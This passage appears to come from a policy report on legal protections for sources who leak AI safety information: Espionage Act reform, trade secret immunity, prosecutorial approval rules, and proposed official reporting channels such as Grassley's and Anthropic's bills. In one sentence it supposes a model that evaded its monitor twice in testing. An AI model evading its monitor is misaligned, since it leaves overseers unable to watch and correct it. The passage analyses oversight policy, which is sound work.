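Representative Rashida Tlaib introduced the *Daniel Ellsberg Press Freedom and Whistleblower Protection Act of 2026* in the House in March. It would give people charged under § 793 or § 798 a public-interest defence if they acted to tell the public about a violation of law, an abuse of authority or a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". In most leak cases, prosecutors would also have to prove that the defendant specifically intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The main leak provisions would apply only to people with official access to classified information.

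This would help a government evaluator with a security clearance, and those provisions would no longer apply to an engineer without one. But it would not affect charges of trade secret theft, violating § 1905 or lying to the FBI, which are more realistic for most AI sources.

The defence also depends on the source's purpose, so the jury would not have to weigh the harm. A sincere source who published instructions for a weapon could use this defence. In *The Public Interest Defense*, Thoelecke (2026) argues for a narrower defence, limited to whistleblowers who reveal government wrongdoing responsibly.

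The American Civil Liberties Union and the Freedom of the Press Foundation support Tlaib's bill, according to Watershed Voice (2026). When Tlaib tried to add a similar defence to a military spending bill, The Intercept (2022) reported that earlier attempts to reform the Espionage Act had never got far. The next Congress may be more receptive. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But Tlaib would have to reintroduce the bill in January, and President Trump could veto it.

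**Wider trade secret immunity.** *From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion* (Graves and Katyal, 2021) considers new laws to balance secrecy against the public interest, drawing on the #MeToo movement and workplace protection statutes. The older *Public Concern* proposes making it harder for companies to get early court orders against people who publish newsworthy trade secrets, which would help newspapers more than the engineers who leak to them.

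Menell's reasoning counts against extending the immunity to disclosures made to journalists, because a reporter has no duty to keep the secret. Trade secret owners already think the immunity is too broad. According to an article on JD Supra, requiring a suspected violation places no practical limit on disclosure because there are thousands of laws. Congress could more easily cover disclosures to independent evaluators who accept a legal duty of confidentiality. That would protect an engineer who took a finding to METR, and would fit Menell's idea of a trusted intermediary.

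A new policy could require prosecutors to get approval from a top Justice Department official before charging a press source over safety information, and could reserve charges for sources who sold the information or revealed hazardous details. The approval requirement has a precedent in trade secret law. When Congress passed the Economic Espionage Act in 1996, Attorney General Janet Reno promised that for five years no prosecutor would bring a charge under it without personal approval from one of the department's most senior officials.

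The department could adopt such a policy without Congress, but a later attorney general could withdraw it just as easily. Senior approval also tends to favour people with connections. Pozen found that control over referrals helped shield high-ranking officials from prosecution. Requiring the developer's consent would be worse, because the company could choose which of its critics to spare.

**Stronger official channels** are the reform with the broadest support. The Office of Senator Chuck Grassley says 22 groups backed his AI Whistleblower Protection Act in one letter, and argues that companies' confidentiality agreements discourage staff from going to the federal government. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

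Anthropic's draft federal bill would go further by giving the Commerce Department power to act on a warning. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), registered outside evaluators would have to report certain imminent risks to the department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt a model, but only if there were a foreseeable, near-term risk of it killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. A model that had evaded its monitor twice in testing would probably not qualify. The bill would also override some state AI laws, which is a good reason to be careful about a proposal from a company it would regulate.

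The Banks and Gillibrand bill also sets a 72-hour deadline for telling the Pentagon about acute national security risks. The company sends that notice, so an engineer whose managers had ignored a warning would have to rely on the same company to pass it on.

Better reporting channels would weaken the argument that insiders go to the press only as a last resort. If an engineer could report a danger that broke no law to an agency that had to answer quickly and could stop a release, going straight to a reporter would be much harder to excuse.
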